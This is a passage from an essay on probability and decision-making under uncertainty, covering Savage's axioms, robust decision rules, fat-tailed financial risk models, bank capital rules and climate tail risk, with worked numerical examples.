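Arguments about ergodicity concern the processes that generate events, but the main defence of subjective probability does not depend on what those processes are like. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose choices are consistent must act as if they gave every event a probability, however little they know about it. Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem in 1954, and the theorem is a large part of why mainstream economists stopped separating risk from uncertainty.

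### The betting argument

Suppose a woman is willing to buy or sell two kinds of ticket at prices she sets. One pays $1 if war breaks out this year, and the other pays $1 if it does not. If she prices each at 30 cents, a customer can buy one of each for 60 cents. Exactly one of them will win, so she pays out $1 and loses 40 cents whether or not war breaks out. If she prices each at 70 cents, the customer can sell her the pair for $1.40, and she again loses 40 cents because she collects only $1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

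The rule for adding probabilities has a similar basis. Suppose a director of the $100 million plant prices a ticket on strong demand at 20 cents, one on moderate demand at 50 cents, and one on "strong or moderate demand" at 80 cents. An opponent sells her the last ticket for 80 cents and buys the other two from her for a total of 70 cents. The payouts cancel whatever demand turns out to be, so she loses 10 cents. De Finetti proved that a person can rule out every such set of bets, known as a Dutch book, only if her prices obey the ordinary rules of probability.

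Setting prices that obey the rules of probability protects a bettor against certain losses but not against likely ones. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if war breaks out and another pays a dollar if it doesn't. Prices of 30 and 70 cents rule out a certain loss, and so do prices of 90 and 10.

The argument also has the hidden premise that she must quote a single price for each ticket and let the customer decide whether to buy or sell. Suppose instead that she would buy the war ticket for 20 cents or sell it for 50, and would buy the no-war ticket for 50 cents or sell it for 80. A customer who buys both tickets from her pays $1.30 for a guaranteed dollar, and one who sells her both gets only 70 cents. Nobody can make her lose for certain, even though she has not settled on a single probability of war. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the British game theorist Ken Binmore (2017)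 calls the premise very strong and wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it.

### Declining the bet

Critics add that a sensible person can refuse to bet. In his summary of *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay says that he and King neither know nor care which horse will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, so no bookmaker will profit from their ignorance. He also warns that a person who offers a bet probably knows more about it than the person who accepts.

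His warning is a good reason to refuse bets, but a person can refuse them and still have a probability. Suppose a director thinks that weak demand has a probability of 0.3, and knows that a quarter of the people who trade with her have inside information while the rest buy or sell at random. If someone wants to buy a ticket from her that pays $1 if demand is weak, that is evidence of weak demand, and by Bayes' theorem her probability rises to 0.42. If someone wants to sell her one, it falls to 0.20. She should therefore refuse to sell for less than 42 cents or to buy for more than 20 cents, even though she started with an exact probability of 0.3.

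Defenders of probability reply that people cannot decline real decisions. The directors must either build the plant or not, and if they answer "I don't know", it doesn't get built. Inconsistent probabilities can also lose money even when no opponent sets out to exploit them. Suppose an insurer's shipping department sells cover against war at 30 cents per dollar insured, while its armaments department sells cover against peace at the same price. If they sell equal amounts, the company loses 40 cents on every pair of one-dollar policies whether or not war breaks out, possibly without either department noticing.

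But a forced decision reveals much less than a price does. If the directors care only about expected value and choose to build, they have acted as if the probability of weak demand were below about 0.53. They might put it at 0.3 or 0.5, or have no exact number in mind. Inferring exact probabilities from their choices would require knowing what they would do in many other decisions.

### Savage's theorem

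In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage supposed just that. He divided the world into states, exactly one of which is true, and defined an act as anything that gives an outcome in every state. Building the plant is an act, and so is accepting $1,000 if demand is weak and nothing otherwise. He imagined a person with preferences among all possible acts, including ones that nobody would ever offer her. His main conditions are roughly these:

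- She can rank any two acts or is indifferent between them, and her rankings never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to how she ranks them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- How much she likes an outcome does not depend on the state in which she gets it, and which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
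- She can divide the world into events so small that changing the outcome in any one of them would not reverse a definite preference.

The sure-thing principle is the most disputed of these. Suppose the directors are choosing between two supply contracts, and the government might ban their product. Both contracts would be worth nothing after a ban, and the directors prefer the first. Now suppose both would instead pay $10 million in compensation after a ban. Under the principle, the directors should still prefer the first, because the two contracts would still be worth the same after a ban.

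Savage then derived probabilities from choices. If the person would rather win a prize when demand is weak than when a rival builds, she treats weak demand as the more likely event. To measure her probability of weak demand, she can compare it with a raffle of 1,000 equally likely tickets. If she would rather bet on weak demand than on tickets 1 to 299, but prefers tickets 1 to 301 to weak demand, her probability is about 0.3. The condition about small events ensures that such comparisons narrow her probability to a single number.

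Every act is now a gamble with probabilities attached, so Savage could measure utility as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done in 1944. By convention, the −$100 million outcome has a utility of 0 and the +$200 million outcome has a utility of 1. If a director is indifferent between $50 million for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, $50 million has a utility of 0.6. If she judges the $0 from not building to be as good as the same gamble with a 45% chance of the best outcome, $0 has a utility of 0.45. The expected utility of building is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5, which is more than 0.45, so she builds.

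Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function (apart from the choice of scale), whether or not she calculates anything.

Keynes would have rejected the first condition. His walker under the black clouds will either take his umbrella or leave it, but this does not show that he can compare the likelihood of rain with that of no rain. If he were exactly indifferent between a prize for rain and the same prize for no rain, adding a penny to one prize should make him prefer it. If he cannot compare the two, he may still have no preference even with the extra penny. Savage's theorem assumes that people can always compare their options, so it cannot be used to prove that rational people always can.

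The axioms also require only consistency. Binmore describes a roulette player who feels lucky and bets as if the ball were more likely to land on her numbers. She can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about the wheel. He adds that physicists know quantum theory and relativity are inconsistent where they overlap, but keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

### Small worlds

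Savage valued consistency partly because checking for it helps people find mistakes in their judgement. Suppose a director says that weak demand has a probability of 0.3. She also gives a probability of 0.5 that a rival will build, and says she would raise the probability of weak demand to 0.7 if the rival built and lower it to 0.1 if it did not. Those last three numbers imply that weak demand has a probability of 0.4, not 0.3, so at least one of her numbers has to change. When the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out that Savage's own answers to some hypothetical gambles were inconsistent, Savage changed his answers and kept his axioms.

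On Binmore's reading, a person has to ask what she would believe after each possible course of events and adjust those beliefs until they fit together. Only then does she have a set of probabilities she can trust. She can use Bayes' theorem to work out the adjusted beliefs again instead of remembering them all. Binmore points out that many modern Bayesians work in the opposite direction, starting with probabilities and deriving every later belief from them.

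If twenty developments might affect the plant, and each either happens or doesn't, there are more than a million combinations to consider. Savage therefore limited his theory to what he called a "small world", and wrote that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to go further. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted: people can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large one they have to cross some bridges when they come to them. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, the second half of Savage's book was an attempt to develop quite different ideas for large worlds. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* calls the dangers of using small-world methods on large-world problems "Savage's problem".

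According to the publisher's summary of Binmore's *Rational Decisions*, Savage's theory is inappropriate for scientific discovery and macroeconomics if we take seriously the limit he placed on it. Extra effort would not solve the problem. Nobody thinks, for example, that Isaac Newton should have considered whether a photon could be in two places at once. Binmore still wants to keep the theory because he thinks it is arguably as good a modelling tool as any other. He does not object to statisticians choosing starting probabilities that have worked well on similar problems.

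The limit is hard to apply, because Savage gave no general rule for recognising a small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience. If most of the million combinations could not change the decision, the directors need to examine only the few that could. Analysts defend simple models on these grounds, often reasonably, but this approach does not protect against a toxic chemical that nobody has suspected.

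### Friedman, Lucas and the meaning of Knight

Milton Friedman, who had studied under Knight at Chicago, ignored these limits. He wrote in his 1962 textbook that he did not believe Knight's distinction was valid, and that he followed Savage. Bhide notes in *Frank Knight* that Kenneth Arrow had already expressed a milder doubt. Arrow found that Knight's uncertainties had surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities, and was unsure how much the distinction added.

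Friedman thought it was enough that people behave as if they assigned probabilities. He and Savage had compared them to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion. But a billiards player can see whether his shots go in and practise until they do. The comparison therefore suits an insurer, who sets premiums every year, much better than directors who will build only one plant in their careers.

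Robert Lucas, who did much to bring rational expectations into macroeconomics, was more cautious than Friedman. In *Understanding Business Cycles* (1977), he accepted Knight's distinction and thought that rational expectations would be useful mainly for well-defined events that recur. In cases of uncertainty, he wrote, "economic reasoning will be of no value". Here Lucas conceded more than critics usually ask for, since Keynes had used economic reasoning at length to explain how people behave when they cannot calculate. Lucas treated business cycles as recurrent events that people could learn to respond to, so his theory applies only if the next recession is enough like the previous ones.

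Lucas also needed more than Savage had proved. Savage's conditions allow one director to give weak demand a probability of 0.3 and another to give it 0.9. Under rational expectations, both directors' probabilities match those of the process that generates demand, so they must agree if they have the same information. Kay is right that much of this kind of macroeconomics would collapse without the assumption that subjective probabilities apply everywhere, but the assumption is far from sufficient to support it.

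A decade later, LeRoy and Singell argued in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (1987) that Knight had never denied subjective probabilities. On their reading, he thought that people act as if they have them, and by "uncertainty" he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. One of the two main reasons for a collapse is moral hazard, meaning that insured people take less care. If an insurer promised to cover the plant's losses from weak demand, the directors would have less reason to look for customers.

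The other is adverse selection, where the insurer attracts the worst risks. Suppose half of all firms have a 10% chance of losing $100 million and the other half have a 50% chance, but the insurer cannot tell them apart. To break even on everyone, it must charge each firm $30 million. The safer firms expect to lose only $10 million, so they are likely to refuse. That leaves the insurer with only the riskier firms, and it must charge them $50 million. The safer firms go uninsured, although everybody knows the probabilities.

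This reading fits part of Knight's book. Like Mises, Knight argued that losses with known probabilities become ordinary costs over many ventures and so produce no profit. Profit therefore depends on losses that nobody can pool or insure. The reading also fits his remark that businessmen estimate their own chances.

Kay calls the reinterpretation a rewriting of history. Bhide finds it understandable that readers thought Knight's uncertainty could not be expressed in numbers, because Knight connected it with situations too unusual for objective calculation. Kay and Bhide are closer to Knight's text on this point, because an insurer could deal with honest directors who hid nothing and still have no group of similar plants in which to classify theirs. Bhide also reports that LeRoy and Singell sympathize with readers who conclude that Knight had no clear idea what he was talking about.

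### Choosing by the worst of several probabilities

Other economists accepted that one set of probabilities is sometimes too many to ask for, and changed the theory. In 1989 the Israeli economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that a person may have several sets of probabilities in mind. She works out the expected utility of each option under every set, records the lowest result, and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest:

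V(f) = min over p in C of Σ pₖ · u(fₖ)

Here C is the collection of probability sets, and fₖ is the outcome of option f in state k. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the requirement that the decision-maker can rank every option, but weakened the condition that corresponds to the sure-thing principle so that she can value a hedge.

Suppose the directors can also build a smaller plant, and that utility equals money. They are confident that strong demand has a probability of 0.2. Their best estimate for weak demand is 0.3, but they think any value from 0.2 to 0.6 is defensible. Moderate demand has the remaining probability.

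| Option | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Expected value at best estimate | Lowest expected value in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant | +200 | +50 | −100 | +35 | −10 |
| Small plant | +50 | +30 | −20 | +19 | +4 |
| No plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected utility favours the large plant, while the worst-case rule favours the small one and ranks the large one last. A Bayesian could also choose the small plant by setting the probability of weak demand at 0.6, so this decision alone does not show that the directors lack a single probability.

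A choice between tickets can show that a director isn't using a single probability. Suppose she can take 45 cents in cash, a ticket that pays $1 if demand is weak, or a ticket that pays $1 if it is not. Under the worst-case rule, the tickets are worth 20 and 40 cents, so she takes the cash. With any single probability of weak demand, at least one ticket would be worth 50 cents or more, and she would choose a ticket instead. Many people choose similarly in Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with urns of unknown composition.

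Her caution can make her miss a sure profit. If one seller offers her the first ticket for 25 cents and another offers her the second for 45, she turns down both, even though together they would have cost 70 cents and been certain to pay a dollar. She would accept the pair as a single offer, but people often make decisions one at a time, in different departments or different years.

The rule also depends heavily on the range. If the directors widen the range for the probability of weak demand to run from 0 to 1 (and drop their confidence in the 0.2), only the worst outcome of each option counts, and they will never build anything that could lose money. Even raising the upper limit from 0.6 to 0.7 gives the small plant a lowest expected value of −1, so the directors would build nothing, and someone must therefore explain why 0.6 is defensible and 0.7 is not.

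### Allowing for a wrong model

The American economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent started from a single model that its user does not fully trust. Hansen, in *Uncertainty in Economic Analysis and the Economic Analysis of Uncertainty*, writes that economists should assess what they don't know as well as what they do. He and Sargent adapted robust control, a method engineers use to keep machines stable when the equations describing them are slightly wrong.

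In its simplest form, the directors imagine an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt them but pays a penalty for moving far from their model. If the model's probabilities are pₖ, the opponent's are qₖ and the outcomes are vₖ, an option's value is

V = min over q of [Σ qₖ · vₖ + θ · Σ qₖ · ln(qₖ/pₖ)]

The second sum measures how far the opponent has moved from the directors' original model. A large θ penalizes moving heavily, so the directors stay close to that model. A small θ means that they distrust it.

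If θ is 200 in the plant example, the large plant is worth 8.7 and the small one 17.2, so the directors choose the small one. The opponent's best attack on the large plant raises the probability of weak demand from 0.3 to 0.52. If θ is 500, the large plant is worth 24.1 and the small one 18.3, so the directors choose the large one, as they would if they maximized expected value.

A Bayesian can object that this is ordinary risk aversion, because the formula ranks these options exactly as expected utility does with the original probabilities and a utility of −exp(−v/θ). The objection is correct for a single choice of this kind. But θ should depend on how much data the directors have if it reflects distrust of the model, and not if it reflects a taste for safety.

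Hansen and Sargent base θ on how easily a statistician could use the data to tell the original model from the opponent's. Suppose the directors have records of ten comparable plants and want to know whether the probability of weak demand is 0.3 or 0.5. A statistician who picks whichever number fits the records better will be wrong about 26% of the time, so the directors should take 0.5 seriously. If the choice were between 0.3 and 0.9, the error rate would be only about 1%, and the directors could ignore 0.9.

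Both approaches largely address the complaint that probabilities have no adequate basis. Someone who cannot justify a probability of 0.3 may be able to justify a range of 0.2 to 0.6, and can then check whether the best decision changes within that range. The limits of the range and the size of θ still need to be justified, but a rougher justification is often enough.

Robust models only partly answer the objection that the process may change. The directors have already allowed for shifts within the range of probabilities they consider. But the records of ten old plants rule out a probability of 0.9 only for the market in which those plants operated. A new technology could make 0.9 correct in year fifteen, and directors using a robust model based on the old records would have no warning.

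Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and Hansen and Sargent's formula leave almost entirely unanswered the complaint that nobody can list every outcome. The rule takes the worst result over the states that someone has listed. In the formula, the penalty becomes infinite if the opponent gives any probability to an event that the original model gave zero, so the opponent can only reweight outcomes to which the model already gave some probability.

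Binmore tries to deal with the case where a person has just realised that her list of possible events was too short. He uses the old probabilities to set limits on the new ones. If a ban on the plant's chemical could happen only when demand is weak, its probability lies between 0 and the 0.3 that the directors gave to weak demand. He then evaluates a gamble with an average of the upper and lower limits. The rule is modest but usable once someone has thought of the event. It does not help the directors before then, and they still have to find out what the clean-up would cost.

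## Market data: extreme losses and the failure of financial risk models

Hansen and Sargent's method protects people whose probabilities are slightly wrong, but in financial markets, estimates of the chance of a large loss have sometimes been wrong by a factor of billions. Probability models should work better for markets than for a one-off plant, because exchanges publish prices every day and a bank can check its forecasts against thousands of results. The failures are strong evidence against particular models, especially those that use the normal distribution, or bell curve, but weaker evidence of radical uncertainty, because another probability model would often have done much better.

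### Value-at-Risk

Banks often summarise a portfolio's risk by its Value-at-Risk, the loss they expect to exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period. J.P. Morgan popularised the measure in the 1990s through its RiskMetrics method. *To VaR, or Not to VaR, That is the Question* (2021) quotes the method's central rule that, under the normal curve, results at least 1.65 standard deviations below the average occur only 5% of the time. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the daily changes.

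Suppose a bank owns $80 million of shares with a daily standard deviation of 1%, or $0.8 million, and $120 million of bonds with a daily standard deviation of 0.5%, or $0.6 million. If shares and bonds move independently, the portfolio's standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = $1 million. The bank multiplies this by 1.65 to get a one-day Value-at-Risk of $1.65 million at the 95% level. It should lose more than that on 12 or 13 of the year's 250 trading days. At the 99% level the multiplier is 2.33, so the Value-at-Risk is $2.33 million.

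The result depends on how shares and bonds moved in the past. If they began to fall together every time, the standard deviation would rise to $1.4 million and the 95% figure to $2.31 million. A real portfolio requires many more such estimates. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, write that a large bank's model typically has several thousand risk factors, so the bank must estimate several million parameters, perhaps from less than five years of data. Value-at-Risk also leaves out how bad the worst days are. The figure of $1.65 million is the same whether the bank would lose $2 million or $50 million on a day when losses exceed it.

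### How often extreme moves happen

Under the normal curve, large moves are extraordinarily rare. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom looks similar in the middle but has fat tails, so extreme outcomes are far more common. If we scale it to the same variance as the normal curve, the probability of a loss of at least k standard deviations is [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)]/π. The table compares these probabilities with the normal-curve figures from *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008).

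| Daily loss, in standard deviations | Normal curve: once in | Student t: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 days | 49 days |
| 3 | 741 days | 144 days |
| 5 | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years | 6.6 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years (74,000 trading days) |

Losses of two standard deviations are slightly rarer under the fat-tailed distribution than under the normal one. For the bank's portfolio, the fat-tailed distribution gives a 95% Value-at-Risk of $1.36 million, lower than the normal figure. At 99% it gives $2.62 million, compared with $2.33 million under the normal distribution, and at 99.9% it gives $5.90 million, compared with $3.09 million. A bank that checked only its 95% figure could therefore use the wrong curve for years without noticing. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk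 in Financial Markets* found a similar pattern in the share prices of thirty large American companies from 1996 to 2000. Fat tails made little difference at 95%, but RiskMetrics underestimated risk at higher confidence levels.

Evidence of fat tails was decades old by then. In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot examined long records of cotton prices and found far more large changes than a normal distribution implies. He proposed that the probability of a change larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. He put α at about 1.7 for cotton, so a change twice as large would be only about three times as rare. With an exponent below 2, the variance is infinite, so the standard deviation a bank calculates does not converge to a fixed value, however much data it collects.

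Later researchers had many more prices to work with. *A Theory of Power-Law Distributions in Financial Market Fluctuations* (2003), by Xavier Gabaix and colleagues, reported an exponent of about 3 for stock returns, the same as for the Student t distribution in the table. With that exponent, a move twice as large is about eight times as rare, and the standard deviation is still finite. Mandelbrot was right that the tails are fat, but he probably overstated how fat they are for shares.

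### Long-Term Capital Management and Goldman Sachs

Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics. It bet that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together, and it borrowed more than $25 for every dollar of its own. When Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, investors rushed to the safest bonds and the price gaps widened. Positions in different countries, which the fund had treated as largely separate risks, lost money at once. Roger Lowenstein writes in *When Genius Failed* (2000) that the fund had calculated it was unlikely to lose more than $35 million in a day, but lost $553 million on one Friday. In September, fourteen banks put about $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a disorderly collapse.

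Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, recalls in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that at least two partners called the losses a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. He uses Bayes' theorem to argue that such an event is evidence against the model. If someone initially thought the normal curve a million times more likely to be correct than the Student t distribution, one loss of ten standard deviations should lead her to favor the Student t by more than 27 trillion to one.

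In August 2007, David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations "several days in a row". One of the bank's funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. Dowd and colleagues compare the probability of one such day under a normal distribution to that of winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They also dismiss the defence that real losses have fat tails, arguing that moving the decimal point by a hundred places makes no practical difference. They are wrong about this, because fat tails can make such a day a once-in-295-years event, which is unlucky but plausible.

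Fat tails alone don't explain losses this large several days in a row. If the days were independent, even the Student t distribution would produce two consecutive losses of that size only about once in 22 million years. More likely, Goldman had measured its standard deviation in calmer conditions. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argue that many funds held similar positions and that forced selling by some of them caused losses at the others. If this made daily moves five times as large as usual, a loss reported as 25 standard deviations was really five. The process generating returns had changed, partly because so many funds were following similar models.

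The science writer Chivers (2020), reviewing Kay and King's book, agrees that a model has failed if it implies such days. He concludes that people should keep using probabilities, but with wider error bars and room for unknown events. This is a good answer to the failure of the bell curve, but a bank that accepts it still has to decide how much wider to make the error bars.

### Mortgage securities

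Correlation, the tendency of losses to occur together, did even more damage in the market for mortgage securities. Banks pooled home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the senior layer lost money only after the layers below it were wiped out. Rating agencies gave most of the senior layers their highest grade, AAA.

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior layer loses money only if at least 16 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country. If they do, each loan has a 23% chance of default, and otherwise it has a 3% chance. Each loan still has a 5% chance overall, because 0.1 × 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.05, but the senior layer now loses money almost one time in ten.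 An analyst who got every individual default probability right but assumed independence would underestimate the senior layer's chance of a loss by a factor of more than 2,000.

Banks then bought lower layers from many pools and repackaged them as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which had senior layers of their own. These senior layers looked safe if losses in one pool had little to do with losses in another. But when house prices fall nationwide, the same layer fails in nearly every pool. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the rating agency Standard & Poor's put the chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12%. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

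The simpler securities did much better. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that AAA securities made directly from home loans had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013. The largest errors were therefore in the securities that depended most on the assumed correlation.

American house prices had fallen nationwide in the 1930s, so the rating agencies didn't need to imagine anything new to avoid this mistake. They also had a motive for optimism, since the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. But even an honest analyst in 2005 would have struggled to justify putting the chance of a nationwide fall at 10% rather than 2% or 20%, and the rating depended on that number. The case supports the critics' complaint that probabilities can lack an adequate basis more than their complaint that nobody can list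 all the possible outcomes.

### Taleb on rare events

Taleb generalises from markets to other fields with fat tails. He argues that in these fields a few extreme events determine the average, and that a sample of ordinary size probably won't include them. He notes that under some fat-tailed distributions, 92% of observations fall below the true average.

Suppose losses from industrial accidents start at $1 million and have a tail exponent of 1.1 above that. The average loss is $11 million, but 93% of losses are smaller. The largest 1% of accidents cause about two-thirds of the total damage. An insurer with ten accidents on record has a 48% chance of never having seen one as large as the average, so it will probably set its premiums too low. If the exponent were 3, the largest 1% would cause only about 5% of the damage, and a record of past losses would be a much better guide. Taleb's warning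 is therefore more serious for insurers of rare disasters than for investors in ordinary shares.

A fat-tailed model is still a probability model, although people often cite this argument as a case for radical uncertainty. The Student t distribution gives a probability to every possible size of loss, and the probabilities add up to one. An insurer who knew the exponent could calculate exactly the right premium for the accidents. Radical uncertainty arises if the insurer has no adequate basis for choosing the exponent, or if the next accident is of a kind that its policies do not mention. Fat tails make both problems worse, because the events that would reveal the mistake are so rare and so costly. Taleb advises worrying less about estimating the chance of a rare event and more about limiting the harm it could do.

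### The statisticians' reply and the bank rules

Statisticians have a branch of mathematics for this problem, called extreme value theory. Its main result is that for most common distributions, losses above a high enough threshold follow roughly the same family of curves:

P(loss exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold, β sets the scale and ξ sets how fat the tail is. When ξ is positive, it is one divided by the tail exponent. An analyst can fit the curve to the largest losses alone.

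The method replaces a bad assumption with a rough estimate. Suppose an analyst gets an exponent of 3 from the 100 largest losses on record. Her standard error is about 0.3, so anything from 2.4 to 3.6 is plausible. If losses of five standard deviations occur every 2.5 years, she can conclude only that losses of 25 standard deviations occur once every 120 to 820 years. This is far better than an estimate of 10¹³⁵ years, and precise enough for a bank to see that such a loss could happen. The method also assumes that the tail has the same shape beyond the data and that the market does not change.

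A second improvement is to replace Value-at-Risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Suppose a trader sells insurance that costs him $50 million on 0.5% of days and nothing on the rest. His 99% Value-at-Risk, ignoring premiums, is zero because he loses money on fewer than 1% of days. His expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of days is $10 million. Expected shortfall makes it harder to hide rare, large losses, but the bank still has to know how likely and how large those losses are.

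Regulators have been slow to adopt expected shortfall, which is part of the new market-risk rules of the Basel Committee, the body that sets international standards for banks. The European Commission has delayed the rules by two years and has no power to postpone them further. In June 2026 it adopted temporary changes to them, including a multiplier that offsets the extra capital some banks would need. According to the EBA (2026), the EU's banking regulator, the changes would apply from 1 January 2027, but in August the European Parliament and Council were still examining them.

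In March 2026, American regulators published a new proposal under which banks would use a standard formula for market risk unless supervisors approved their own models, one trading desk at a time (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). Those models would use expected shortfall (ActiveViam, *The Basel endgame*). The proposal would remove banks' own models for credit and operational risk (RegAlert, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). ISDA, the derivatives industry's association, objects that parts of the proposal do not match economic risk closely enough (*US Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update*, 2026). The Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules on 1 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

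### Simple ratios against complex ones

The regulators' retreat from internal models raises the question of whether a cruder measure of safety would work better. The crudest is the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) by its total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but gives safer assets less weight. A bank might have $4 of capital and $100 of assets, half in mortgages with a weight of 50% and half in government bonds with a weight of zero. Its leverage ratio is 4%, but its risk-weighted assets are $25, so its risk-weighted ratio is 16%.

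Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted capital ratios that about 100 of the world's largest banks had just before the 2008 crisis. The 37 banks that later failed or needed rescue had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. But among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor of failure.

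*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 116 large banks, 42 of which failed. A rule that flagged every bank with a leverage ratio below 4.15% caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. It caught the Swiss bank UBS, whose ratio was 1.7%, but would have missed the American bank Wachovia, at 5.6%, which had lent heavily to risky home buyers. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing which banks failed, so it would probably do somewhat worse in another crisis.

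Aikman and colleagues also simulated banks that used their own models to decide how much capital to hold against company loans. The target was for losses to exceed capital only once in 1,000 years. When the banks estimated default rates from the previous five years, losses exceeded capital ten times as often, because the banks cut their capital after each quiet period. They held about two-thirds as much capital as banks using simple weights, but the simple weights still did better when the researchers scaled them down to require the same average amount. The banks' models met the target with about twenty years of data. They also beat the simple weights on the riskiest loans.

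The researchers take their results as evidence that finance involves uncertainty and not just risk, but their own explanation is an ordinary statistical one. A model with many parameters fits chance patterns in a small sample, while a simple rule has a steady bias but less random error. Statisticians can show this in a simulation where every probability exists and only the data are limited. The results therefore support using simple rules when data are scarce, but they don't show that the probabilities were impossible to find.

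Simple ratios also have a weakness, because banks change their behaviour in response to them. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found that the leverage ratio was the best single predictor of failure among 76 large banks overall, but that the risk-weighted ratio was better in North America. Regulators there had already been limiting leverage before the crisis, so banks may have met the limit by buying riskier assets. In *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, Grill, Lang and Smith conclude that a leverage requirement encourages slightly more risk-taking, but that the extra capital more than makes up for it. Buckmann and colleagues also found that combining the leverage ratio with the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding worked best when the aim was to catch more than 80% of failures, which supports using several rough measures rather than relying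 on one.

### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Fat tails can also cause problems for the expected utility rule. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman considered a society that must learn from limited data how widely its future consumption might vary. If the logarithm of consumption follows a normal curve with an unknown spread, Bayes' theorem gives a fat-tailed Student t distribution for the next outcome. Weitzman proved that the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite for any finite number of observations.

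An example shows how the sum can grow without limit. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The table shows these values multiplied by two sets of probabilities.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Fat tail: probability | Product | Thinner tail: probability | Product |
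|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

If the pattern continues, the products for the thinner tail add up to about 1.11, while those for the fat tail are 1 at every step, so their sum grows without limit. In Weitzman's own model, the fat-tail products themselves eventually increase from one step to the next. A society that followed the rule would give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst cases.

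William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption must not fall too fast. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, society would have to spend without limit to prevent other remote catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, and that people do not treat tiny risks this way. In his own model, disaster occurred only if several things went wrong together, including a failure to cut emissions as the danger became clear.

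Nordhaus is right that the infinity depends on the assumptions. If consumption could never fall below a thousandth of today's level, the fat-tail column would add up to 3. If the floor were a millionth, it would add up to 6, and economists can't determine the right floor from temperature records. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist, but argued that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst puts it. Governments can still compare how much different policies would reduce the chance of severe warming, but they have much less reason to trust a single figure for expected damage when most of it comes from outcomes nobody has data on.

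## The forecasting record of economic models in crises

Before 2008, banks' risk models rated some losses as practically impossible. Economic forecasters rarely claim that a recession is impossible, but they almost never predict one a year ahead. The forecasters' record, which critics of probability models often cite, is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the forecasts are single numbers for growth. A forecaster who has the probabilities right can still miss every recession when giving only a single number.

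### Recessions that forecasters missed

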